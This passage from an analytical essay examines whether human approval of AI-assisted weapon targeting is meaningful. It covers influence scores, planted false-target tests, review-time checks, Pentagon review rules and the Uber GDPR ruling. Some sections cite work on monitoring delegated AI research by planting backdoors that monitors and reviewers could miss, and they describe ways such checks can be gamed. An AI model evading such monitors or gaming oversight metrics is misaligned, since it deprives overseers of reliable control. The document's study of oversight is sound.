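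According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated a narrow understanding of the paragraph, saying that it does not preclude autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless, but a weapon authorised in advance to protect itself might fire at something its commander had never considered as a target.

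Human Rights Watch found that the final report also removed references to design and development. Since explainability was dropped too, little remains of what Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted from designers. An army could respect every limit on time and area and still give its operators a screen that shows the system's verdict without the reasons for it.

A less noticed change concerned soldiers' understanding of the weapon. The December text required states to ensure, through testing and training, that the weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that his revision would instead ensure that the capabilities and limitations "can be understood". He described the adopted report in the same terms. He was right about the difficulty, but a state could meet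 the revised wording with a manual that nobody reads. The Patriot crews of 2003 could perhaps have understood their system's faults, but nobody had taught them what the tests had found.

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Jurist reported that the experts have a two-year mandate, until the end of 2028, to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterward whether it is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

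The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate. The experts have time to add numbers to the limits, but they may have less reason to, because although governments can more easily accept a strict limit that does not bind them, they can also more easily ignore it.

### How a button could take a weapon outside the rules

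Even binding and precise limits would apply only to weapons the instrument covers. The December text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This description would probably exclude systems that only recommend targets, such as Lavender and Maven, and therefore most of the real cases in which critics have complained of rubber-stamp approval.

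The light-bulb room might also fall outside it. If pressing the button counts as human intervention, the weapon is not autonomous, and the limits on time, area and number of attacks do not apply. They would all apply if the bulb were wired straight to the trigger. An army could therefore avoid the limits by having a person press the button, which would give it an incentive to use rubber-stamp approval.

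In September the chair closed part of this gap by recording the group's understanding that the description depends on what a system is *capable* of doing, whatever its designers intended. The description would therefore cover a system like Patriot, which has an automatic mode, even when its crew had to consent to each shot. To fall outside it, an army would need a weapon that could not fire without someone pressing the button, which is harder than changing a setting but not difficult to build.

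He also explained that a weapon may fall outside the description if it attacks a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves. The description still covers a weapon that chooses what to attack within a category of targets. This is close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's distinction between a salvo at a known line of tanks and a Brimstone searching its box. The boundary is sensible, although an army could be tempted to describe every vehicle in a valley as one formation.

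Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid the larger gap because their requirement covers all weapons, autonomous or not. The light-bulb room would be at L3, and the army would need other states to agree to an exception. Drafters who wanted to keep the narrower Geneva description could instead say that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person had the time and information to refuse. Someone would then have to find out whether a particular operator's approval had made any difference.

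## Measuring what the human adds to the decision

Engineers have tried to measure how much difference an operator makes, which would give a requirement of human control a firmer basis than the word "meaningful". The most developed measure correctly gives the person in the light-bulb room a score of zero. But an operator who refuses strikes at random can score as well as one who refuses only the machine's mistakes, so the measure also needs a check on accuracy. The best candidate is to insert false targets among the real ones and count how many the operator catches, as airports do with fake guns in baggage X-rays.

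### A score for influence

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed the measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They reason that control cannot be meaningful unless the person has some causal effect on the outcome. They measure that effect by asking how well someone could predict the outcome from the machine's output alone, and if the prediction would always be right, the person had no effect.

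The model uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. The score is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, strike or no strike, and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the recommendation. A score of 0 means the recommendation determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means it gives no information about the outcome.

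Suppose a machine recommends a strike in half of all cases, and an operator departs from "strike" and "no strike" equally often. Half the cases then end in a strike, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the operator departs from the machine in a share *e* of cases, the score is

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

An operator who always agrees with the machine scores 0. One who disagrees 1% of the time scores about 0.08, and one who disagrees 5% of the time scores about 0.29 (0.05 × 4.32 plus 0.95 × 0.074). An operator who disagrees half the time, for example by ignoring the machine and tossing a coin, scores the maximum of 1.

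The person in the light-bulb room scores 0 because the bulb determines whether the weapon fires. An operator whose commander reverses every refusal also scores 0, because Z is what actually happens, regardless of what the operator wanted. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of freedom as well as a lack of thought.

The mathematics assumes that the whole arrangement is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that the probabilities do not drift and that a long enough record is representative. Operators who tire or gradually stop checking violate this assumption. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals when behaviour is changing. A score that fell month by month would be more interesting to someone investigating rubber stamps than any single value.

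The model also leaves out time. An operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it get the same score if they have the same information and make the same choices, even if the veto must come within two seconds.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has a separate source of information, such as a camera where the machine uses radar. They compared operator and machine by sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from things that resemble them. When the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, the operator's score fell below 20%, and when it was triple, the score was close to zero. When the two were equal, the operator scored 40–60% if both sensitivities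 were high and 60–80% if both were low.

The operator's values could matter more than his or her ability to identify targets. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the score rose from under 10% to 40–50% if the operator weighed mistakes very differently from the machine's designers, for instance by caring much more about hitting civilians. A rational operator then has reason to distrust even a very sensitive machine.

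Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their result also creates a problem for any treaty that would set a minimum score. If the operator and the designers want the same things, a conscientious operator's score falls towards zero as the machine improves, so an army could meet the minimum by buying a worse machine.

### What people did in the laboratory

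The weapon example describes an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments on what real people do. In the first, 60 students played a factory inspector who judges from the length of a rectangle whether an item is intact or defective. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified the item. A weak system was right 69% of the time and a good one 87%. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that a participant working alone could do about as well as one or the other. Each student did 100 rounds with each system, and only the last 50 counted.

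The second experiment gave 30 other students the difficult version and two good systems. One of these systems raised the alarm far more readily than the students' incentives justified. In the table, "computed" is the ideal operator's score and "measured" is the participants' average score, based on what they actually did.

| Participant | System | Computed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
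| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Good, but too ready to raise the alarm | 73% | 85% |

The predictions were mostly close. In both experiments, the large errors came when weak participants had a good system. These students overestimated themselves and took on nearly four times as much responsibility as they should have. In the first experiment, their sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have made better decisions by always following the square. A regulator who looked only at the influence score would have judged their greater involvement favorably.

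Participants also rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Weak participants gave themselves 2.5 with the good system and 4.3 with the weak one, while good participants gave themselves 3.9 with the good system and 4.9 with the weak one. Across the six conditions, average measured responsibility and average felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94. An army might therefore learn something by asking its operators, in confidence, whether they feel they make a difference. But six averages are not much evidence, and the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the participant had done. Self-reports would also be the easiest measure to game, because an operator could give the answer the commander wanted.

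### A zero score and a ruined tank of milk

An operator can score low without having done anything wrong. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full tank is empty.

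Flushing a full tank cost an average of 5,040 shekels, and walking over to check an empty one cost 750. But 99.975% of the alarms were true. Even when an operator suspected a false alarm, flushing would lose about 11 shekels on average, and checking would lose about 748. The rational policy was therefore always to obey the alarm, which makes the operator's score zero.

The researchers then described an accident to five people at the factory. An operator had obeyed a false alarm and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the accident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought the operator was fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. Five people are too few to generalise from, but this is the pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

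The supervisor had a point, though, because in the scenario he had filled that tank himself half an hour earlier and the operator could have called him. The calculation compares obeying the alarm with a fifteen-minute walk and leaves out the phone call. A reviewer of targets may also have an easy check, such as calling an analyst, and a model that omits it will make blind approval look more rational than it is.

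*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two further scores for investigating a single decision. The first compares the probabilities the operator should have assigned, given everything he or she knew, with those supported by the machine's information alone and those supported by the operator's own observations alone. The closer the probabilities the operator should have assigned are to those based on the machine's information alone, the lower the score. The second rates the operator's action, giving 1 to the best choice based on the information available at the time and less to worse choices.

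Someone in the light-bulb room who had good reason to trust the bulb could score 1 for the action and 0 for information, which describes the situation rather well. However, the action score falls exponentially as the chosen action gets worse than the best one, and how much worse it is depends on the value someone assigns to each outcome, including a civilian's death. An army that set those values could therefore make almost any approval look reasonable.

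### Two operators with the same score

An operator's influence can make decisions worse as easily as better. Suppose a machine makes 500 recommendations to strike and 500 not to, and 25 of each are wrong. The table compares four operators.

| What the operator does | Influence score | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 50 |
| Departs in 50 cases chosen at random | 0.29 | About 95 |
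| Departs in exactly the 50 cases where the machine is wrong | 0.29 | 0 |
| Does the opposite every time | 0 | 950 |

The second and third operators get the same score, although the second almost doubles the number of mistakes and the third removes them all. If a treaty required a score of at least 0.25, a reluctant army could meet this requirement by telling its operators to overrule the machine in about one case in 24, without examining any of the cases.

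The army could also raise its score by choosing which cases to count. Suppose a machine scans 10,000 objects and flags 100 as targets. The operator approves 95 of these, refuses five at random and never strikes anything else. Over all 10,000 objects, the score is about 0.04. Over the 100 flagged objects, the score is a perfect 1, because the recommendation is always "strike" and so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the operator's decision. A rule requiring this measure would have to specify that the count includes every object the machine dismissed.

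Conversely, careful agreement looks like no review at all. An operator who studies every target for an hour and finds that the machine is right each time scores 0. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to build and test software, suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An operator whose first answers are usually right must have examined the evidence, even if he or she never overrules the machine. An operator avoiding the work could write "strike" every time, but the record would then contain strikes even for objects that the machine had dismissed.

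The same paper proposes comparing how often an operator overrules the machine with how often the machine is wrong. It states that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, but that is too strong, because the number of cases matters. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, there is a 37% chance that 100 in a row are all correct, and an operator who approved them all may have been careful. With an error rate of 10%, the figure reported for Lavender, the chance that 200 in a row are all correct is less than one in a billion. An operator who approved all 200 almost certainly approved some errors, but may still have been diligent if nothing on the screen could have revealed them.

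*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a general framework for human oversight, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, after accounting for the risks that human intervention introduces. By that standard, the students who did worse than their machine provided negative oversight. In war, nobody may ever learn which strikes were mistakes, so a test needs cases with known answers.

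### Planting false targets

The army could invent such cases. It would mix false targets into an operator's queue, for instance a family car with the heat signature of an armoured vehicle, and count how many the operator refused. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report on AI companies that delegate research to AI systems. They would plant flaws, such as a backdoor hidden in a code change, and measure the share that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers catch. They would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, and count how many those people reject. They point out that American clinical laboratories already have to test samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside patients' samples.

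A modest number of planted false targets can reveal rubber-stamp approval. An operator who catches one false target in ten on average has only a 4% chance of missing 30 in a row. So if someone misses all 30, we can be 95% confident that their true detection rate is below about 10%. The test is less precise for good operators, since one who catches 27 of 30 might have a true rate anywhere from about 75% upwards.

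If one case in 50 is a plant, an operator who reviews 60 cases a day needs 25 days to produce 30 results. An operator who reviews five a week would need nearly six years, so for slower work the army would have to pool the results of a whole unit. The test is therefore most practical where approvals are most frequent, which is also where people are most likely to stop thinking about them.

An operator could catch every planted false target by refusing everything, so the test also needs targets known to be genuine, perhaps old cases that later evidence confirmed. The operator's score is the share of false targets refused minus the share of genuine targets refused, which medical statisticians call Youden's index. An operator who approves everything or refuses everything scores 0. One who refuses 5% at random also scores 0 on average, which fixes the main fault of the influence score.

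The result depends on the whole arrangement as much as on the operator. Someone in the light-bulb room would miss all 30 false targets, however conscientious they were, because the bulb looks the same each time. An army that used the results only to discipline operators would be setting them up as crumple zones, to be blamed for the system's failures. It should first find out whether anyone could have spotted the false targets from the information on the screen.

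Live testing is dangerous because if an operator approves a false target, the safeguard that should stop the weapon from attacking it could fail. Planting false targets is reasonably safe if hours pass between approval and attack, as with planned strikes on buildings. For a ship's defensive gun, which fires within seconds, such tests probably belong in a simulator, where the crew know that no real threat is coming.

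### What airports have learned

Airports have long tested their screeners with planted targets. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was fictional. Under European rules, screeners who miss too many of these images need extra training and must pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta and colleagues explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

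One purpose of the system is to counter people's tendency to miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets fell from half of all cases to 1%. An operator reviewing a good targeting system faces the same problem, because the false targets they need to catch are rare and become rarer as the machine improves.

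Planting known targets can help people find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter T among a crowd of Ls. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials with a known T among 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials and raised hardly any false alarms. But when students had to look for both a T and an O, they mostly improved at finding whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planting one letter drew students' attention towards its features without making them search more of the display.

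For weapons, this suggests that an operator who often sees planted school buses will get better at spotting school buses, but may do no better at spotting a man who merely shares a militant's name. The planted cases would have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, and somebody would have to keep adding new ones.

Chen and Howe (2016) got less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which compared two ways of using the same amount of labour in a simulated search for tumours. Either two people checked each image independently, or one person checked the images with many planted tumours mixed in. With more realistic images, planting raised both the number of tumours found and the number of false alarms. The observers had become readier to say "tumour" but were apparently no better at recognising one, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. *Individual differences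 predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven methods one team had tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and false alarms increased too.

A false alarm has different consequences in targeting. An operator who becomes more willing to refuse strikes will spare some civilians but also some lawful targets, which may endanger the army's own soldiers. Campaigners might welcome that trade-off, but an army would have to decide how much of it to accept.

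Tests with planted images have probably overstated screeners' performance. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. Yet *Individual differences* mentions miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners looking for rare targets. Good Morning America reported that American screeners did poorly in a later round of undercover tests, though better than two years before. The figures are not directly comparable, because undercover testers choose how to hide an object and have to get through the whole checkpoint. Still, a high score on planted images does not guarantee a high score on other tests.

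Part of the reason may be that the fake images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners rated 34% as technically flawed or as showing an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners can learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect such tests to overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

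An army under pressure to show good results could also plant obvious fakes, warn the crews, schedule its best operators for the test or discard bad results. Data can be incomplete even without cheating. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that some airports had failed to report their results to the national database between 2009 and 2014. It recommended requiring airports to submit complete data. A later GAO report noted that the Transportation Security Administration had found deficiencies in its own undercover tests in 2015.

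### Minutes per approval

A much easier check needs only two numbers, the reviewer time available and the number of approvals. Suppose ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, for a total of 4,800 minutes. If they approve 1,200 targets, they spend an average of at most four minutes on each, and less if they take breaks or refuse any targets. If a competent review takes 30 minutes, at most 160 of the 1,200 approvals can have had one.

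This calculation can show that operators did not have time to think about a target, though it can never show that they did think about one. An outsider could do it without access to the screen, the intelligence or the operator's mind, but would need the staffing figures and an agreed estimate of how long a proper review takes. Timing experienced reviewers on cases with known answers would be a reasonable way to set that estimate.

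Pistillo and colleagues make a similar calculation for AI companies. If an incident set off 5,000 alerts and people could review about 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take about two years. They concede that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but nobody could clear the backlog quickly and still review each alert properly.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and tracking queue length. If a competent reviewer needs longer than the situation allows, the paper recommends replacing case-by-case approval with limits set beforehand. That recommendation seems right for missile defence.

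If an army had to report minutes per approval, the figure would rise quickly, whether or not operators reviewed targets more carefully. The army could list clerks as reviewers. Operators could leave each target open on the screen without examining it. A commander could bundle 40 vehicles into one approval and report 20 minutes for it, which is only 30 seconds per vehicle. Counting minutes per object struck, instead of per approval, would stop the bundling from raising the figure, but the other two methods would still work.

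Operators also need more than time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that preserve the appearance of control. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently, and checking afterwards whether they were able to change outcomes. Authority and protection are easy to overlook because they do not appear on the operator's screen. One could count how many refusals a superior reversed, and find out what happened to the careers of the people who refused most often. The count of reversals could mislead, though, because a commander could keep it at zero by making operators too afraid to refuse.

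### Adding everything into one score

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) combines partial measures into a single score for a state's control over cyber weapons that choose their own targets. It rates each weapon between 0 and 1 on five dimensions and takes the weighted average.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | The state has analysed the weapon's behaviour in all the conditions of its use |
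| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours pass between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible |
| Audit | 0.10 | Logs of every action survive, and a body outside the unit can review them |

Eleven known cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical defensive system with excellent governance scored 0.91. The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian and is 0.875 in the main example.

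Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and the pass mark are illustrative. They had a language model score the same cases in three separate runs with the same instructions. The scores were similar across runs, and all eleven real operations failed, with none scoring above 0.37. But the imaginary system scored only 0.80 to 0.82, which is also a fail. The scorecard therefore seems more reliable at identifying very poor control than at certifying good control.

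An average lets a high score in one place make up for a low one elsewhere. As Nayak and colleagues point out, a weapon with full marks on everything except Override, where it gets 0.60, scores 0.88 and passes. Rubber-stamping would be a worse problem with a weapon that got zero for Time, because nobody could react before the damage was done, yet with full marks on the rest it would score 0.90 and pass comfortably. A reluctant army would improve whatever was cheapest, probably the logs and the documentation, and leave the operator as hurried as before.

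Nayak and colleagues deal with this by also requiring a minimum mark on each dimension. That is a good rule, but it makes the average redundant, since any weapon that reaches all five minimums also reaches the pass mark. States would do better to adopt the minimums and drop the average.

None of the five dimensions measures what an operator does with the power to abort. The scorecard also excludes any system in which a human authorises each action against each target, so adding a person to press a button could exempt a weapon from the test, as it could under the Geneva text.

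Separate minimums work better when gaming one measure worsens the result on another. Refusing targets at random raises the influence score but lowers accuracy on cases with known answers. Refusing every doubtful target catches more of the planted fakes but also rejects more genuine targets. Slowing the queue gives operators more time per target, although fewer strikes go ahead. The easiest way for an army to score well on every measure without changing how it works would be to tell its operators which targets are fake, so the scheme depends on keeping the list of fakes from the unit being tested.

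## Who decides whether control was meaningful

Any evidence of human control, including a test with planted targets, proves little if the unit being assessed also judges the results. The second premise of the rubber-stamp objection is that the army carrying out an attack also judges whether a person meaningfully controlled it. This is largely true today, because governments review and investigate their own weapons and publish little of what they find, but it does not have to be. In 2023, for example, a Dutch court rejected a company's claim that people had reviewed its software's decisions, because the company could not show that the reviews were more than symbolic.

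### Reviews before a weapon is used

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states party to review any new weapon they develop or acquire and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state's own lawyers normally do this, before any operator has approved a real target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon rules also require legal reviews.

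Outsiders seldom see the results of legal reviews, and the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 would not change that. It says that states "should" conduct the reviews and encourages a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices", bearing in mind national security and commercial secrecy. A government could explain how its lawyers work without disclosing what they had concluded about any weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) also requires senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. This procedure may change, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026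 ordered an update by early September and, as CSIS notes, a review every year after that.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that the weapon, its interface and the crew's training have been shown to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. They must also verify that crews use the training to understand the weapon's limitations, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its use that could lead to failures. A serious review of these points could have caught the gap in the Patriot crews' training before 2003. But a system like Patriot might well be exempt, since the senior review does not cover supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend bases and occupied vehicles.

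Weapons that can fire only at targets an operator has selected are also exempt from senior review. If the department counted pressing the button as selecting the target, the weapon in the light-bulb room would be exempt. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles against equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

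A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially beyond what the officials approved. The list doesn't include the number of targets per operator, so a unit could give each operator ten times as many without triggering a new review. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. The officials who review the weapons are also the ones who may request the waiver. The working group that supports them consists entirely of government employees and serving members of the armed forces.

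CSIS argues that people still read the directive as applying to the drone or missile, and that the department should extend it to the software that selects targets and directs force. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, also identifies a gap in the regulation of AI used to develop targets. He wants the department to adopt meaningful human control as its targeting standard. He thinks it in effect applies that standard already, "albeit in a disjointed form". Outsiders can hardly test this while the reviews are secret.

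They cannot find out how often the reviews happen. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 revision, officials declined for months to say whether the department had approved any autonomous weapon. One of those officials was Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 primer, who by then directed the office that receives requests for review.

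An army has good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses, but an enemy would learn very little from the yearly numbers of reviews, rejections and waivers. Without those numbers, the public cannot tell a demanding procedure from one that officials hardly ever use.

### Investigations after an attack

Only an investigation after an attack can establish what an operator did. The December text uses a stronger verb here, stating that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law. Because these mechanisms are internal, the state that carried out the attack investigates itself, and the text does not specify who should receive the report.

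The trigger for an investigation is also narrow. If a reviewer approves 200 targets without examining them and all of them happen to be lawful, there may be no incident to investigate. The rubber-stamping would come to light only after it had led to a death that looked unlawful.

Internal investigators can be frank, as Hawley was about Patriot, but outsiders can learn from his work only because he published it.

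In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make more evidence available. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the senior review into law, require systems to record "target selection data and logic", and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are especially useful because they can reveal careless approval before anyone dies. The draft also relies on the department's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

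Congress provides a limited outside check. In September 2026, witnesses told it that human approval might not ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In a letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. A single senator can ask such questions publicly but cannot force the Pentagon to answer them.

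### A court that wanted evidence

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. A company could try to get around this by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the software decided. Guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities therefore say that human oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture.

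The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023, after Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that one or more people on its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, it counted against Uber that nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. It also counted against Uber that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation.

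The judges held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, this overturned the lower court's finding and meant the decisions were solely automated, so the drivers' rights applied. In rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola, the court also treated processes such as ride allocation and fraud scoring as automated decisions.

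The court looked for traces that a real review would probably have left, so it did not need an exact definition of "meaningful" or to know what the staff in Kraków had been thinking. It also helped that the company had to prove care, so a record of approvals that looked the same whether or not anyone had considered them counted against it. A critic who has to prove carelessness from such a record will usually lose.

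The ruling also meant that having a token human brought no benefit, because the law treated the decisions as unreviewed. The Geneva description of autonomous weapons could have the opposite effect, because adding a person who only presses a button may exempt a weapon from the rules.

Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding information about its algorithms. In October, a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with an order in the case of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

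A reluctant company could respond by giving every driver a two-minute phone call and then closing their account anyway. That would be harder to expose than no contact, but a court could still ask how often a call had changed the decision.

### British and Dutch rules

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the word "meaningful" into statute, defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, uses this definition in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In practice, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

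The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. A company that may lawfully let software decide, if it gives people a way to contest the result, has less reason to pretend that a human decided, which may be a useful side effect. A strict ban on weapons that act without human approval would give armies more reason to pretend that a human made the decision.

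A statutory definition has not made real review routine. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) again cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator could at least discover this by approaching employers before anyone sued, whereas no outside body routinely does the same with military units.

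The Dutch Data Protection Authority has tried to say in more detail what a reviewer must do. Its consultation text, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on court decisions, research and staff experience. The final guidance, issued in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

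The Dutch rule is a useful addition for targeting. A reviewer who had only Lavender's output could confirm it but not correct it. Under the rule, the reviewer would have to look for something the system might have missed, such as whether a phone had changed hands.

Some respondents to the Dutch regulator's consultation said that nobody can intervene meaningfully if an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Others pointed to techniques for explaining an algorithm's output. If neither an explanation nor independent evidence is available, a regulator should conclude that the human involvement is not meaningful, however hard the reviewer tries.

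### Green's case against relying on the overseer

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when officials mean well. Green (2021) argues that such rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often cannot. Having an overseer then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability, and the overseer may take the blame.

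The Uber case partly supports him. The judges asked whether the Kraków team had carried out real reviews, not whether Uber's fraud software was good enough to justify putting someone's job at risk. If the team had reviewed each case properly, the rule against solely automated decisions would not have applied, however poor the software was. But Uber bore the consequences of the token reviews, and the ruling did not shift blame to the team.

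Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. It could adopt the algorithm only if the public then approved these justifications through a democratic review.

The American senior review resembles the first stage, because officials must approve a weapon before anyone fields it. Green's requirement for evidence would make the review tougher if the department had to test oversight at the pace it planned for war. An army that intended to give reviewers 20 seconds per target would need results, which planted-target tests could supply, showing that people can catch the machine's mistakes in that time.

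The second stage is harder to transfer. An army cannot publish everything about a weapon without helping its enemies, although a legislative committee could examine the evidence in private. The deeper problem is that democratic approval works best when the algorithm affects the people who vote. A city that adopts software to allocate housing has to answer to tenants at the next election. Civilians in Gaza or Minab have no vote in the country that targets them, and its voters may prefer a faster weapon that puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk.

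A legislature's advance approval also cannot replace later checks, because reviewers who do well in the trials that persuade it might, after two months of night shifts, approve targets without examining them.

### How far the comparison reaches

The drivers knew that Uber had closed their accounts, and they could demand their data and sue. The family of someone killed in an air strike may not know which unit was responsible, let alone whether software proposed the target. They would often have to sue a country at war with their own, and a court cannot undo the death.

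Secrecy is also a much stronger defence for an army than for Uber. DiNapoli asks how a constitutional government can control opaque algorithms in "an inherently secretive environment". A judge can order a company to reveal how it detects fraud, but will be more reluctant to order an air force to reveal how it finds missile launchers. Uber could also block an account temporarily while someone spoke to the driver, but a ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile to allow time for review.

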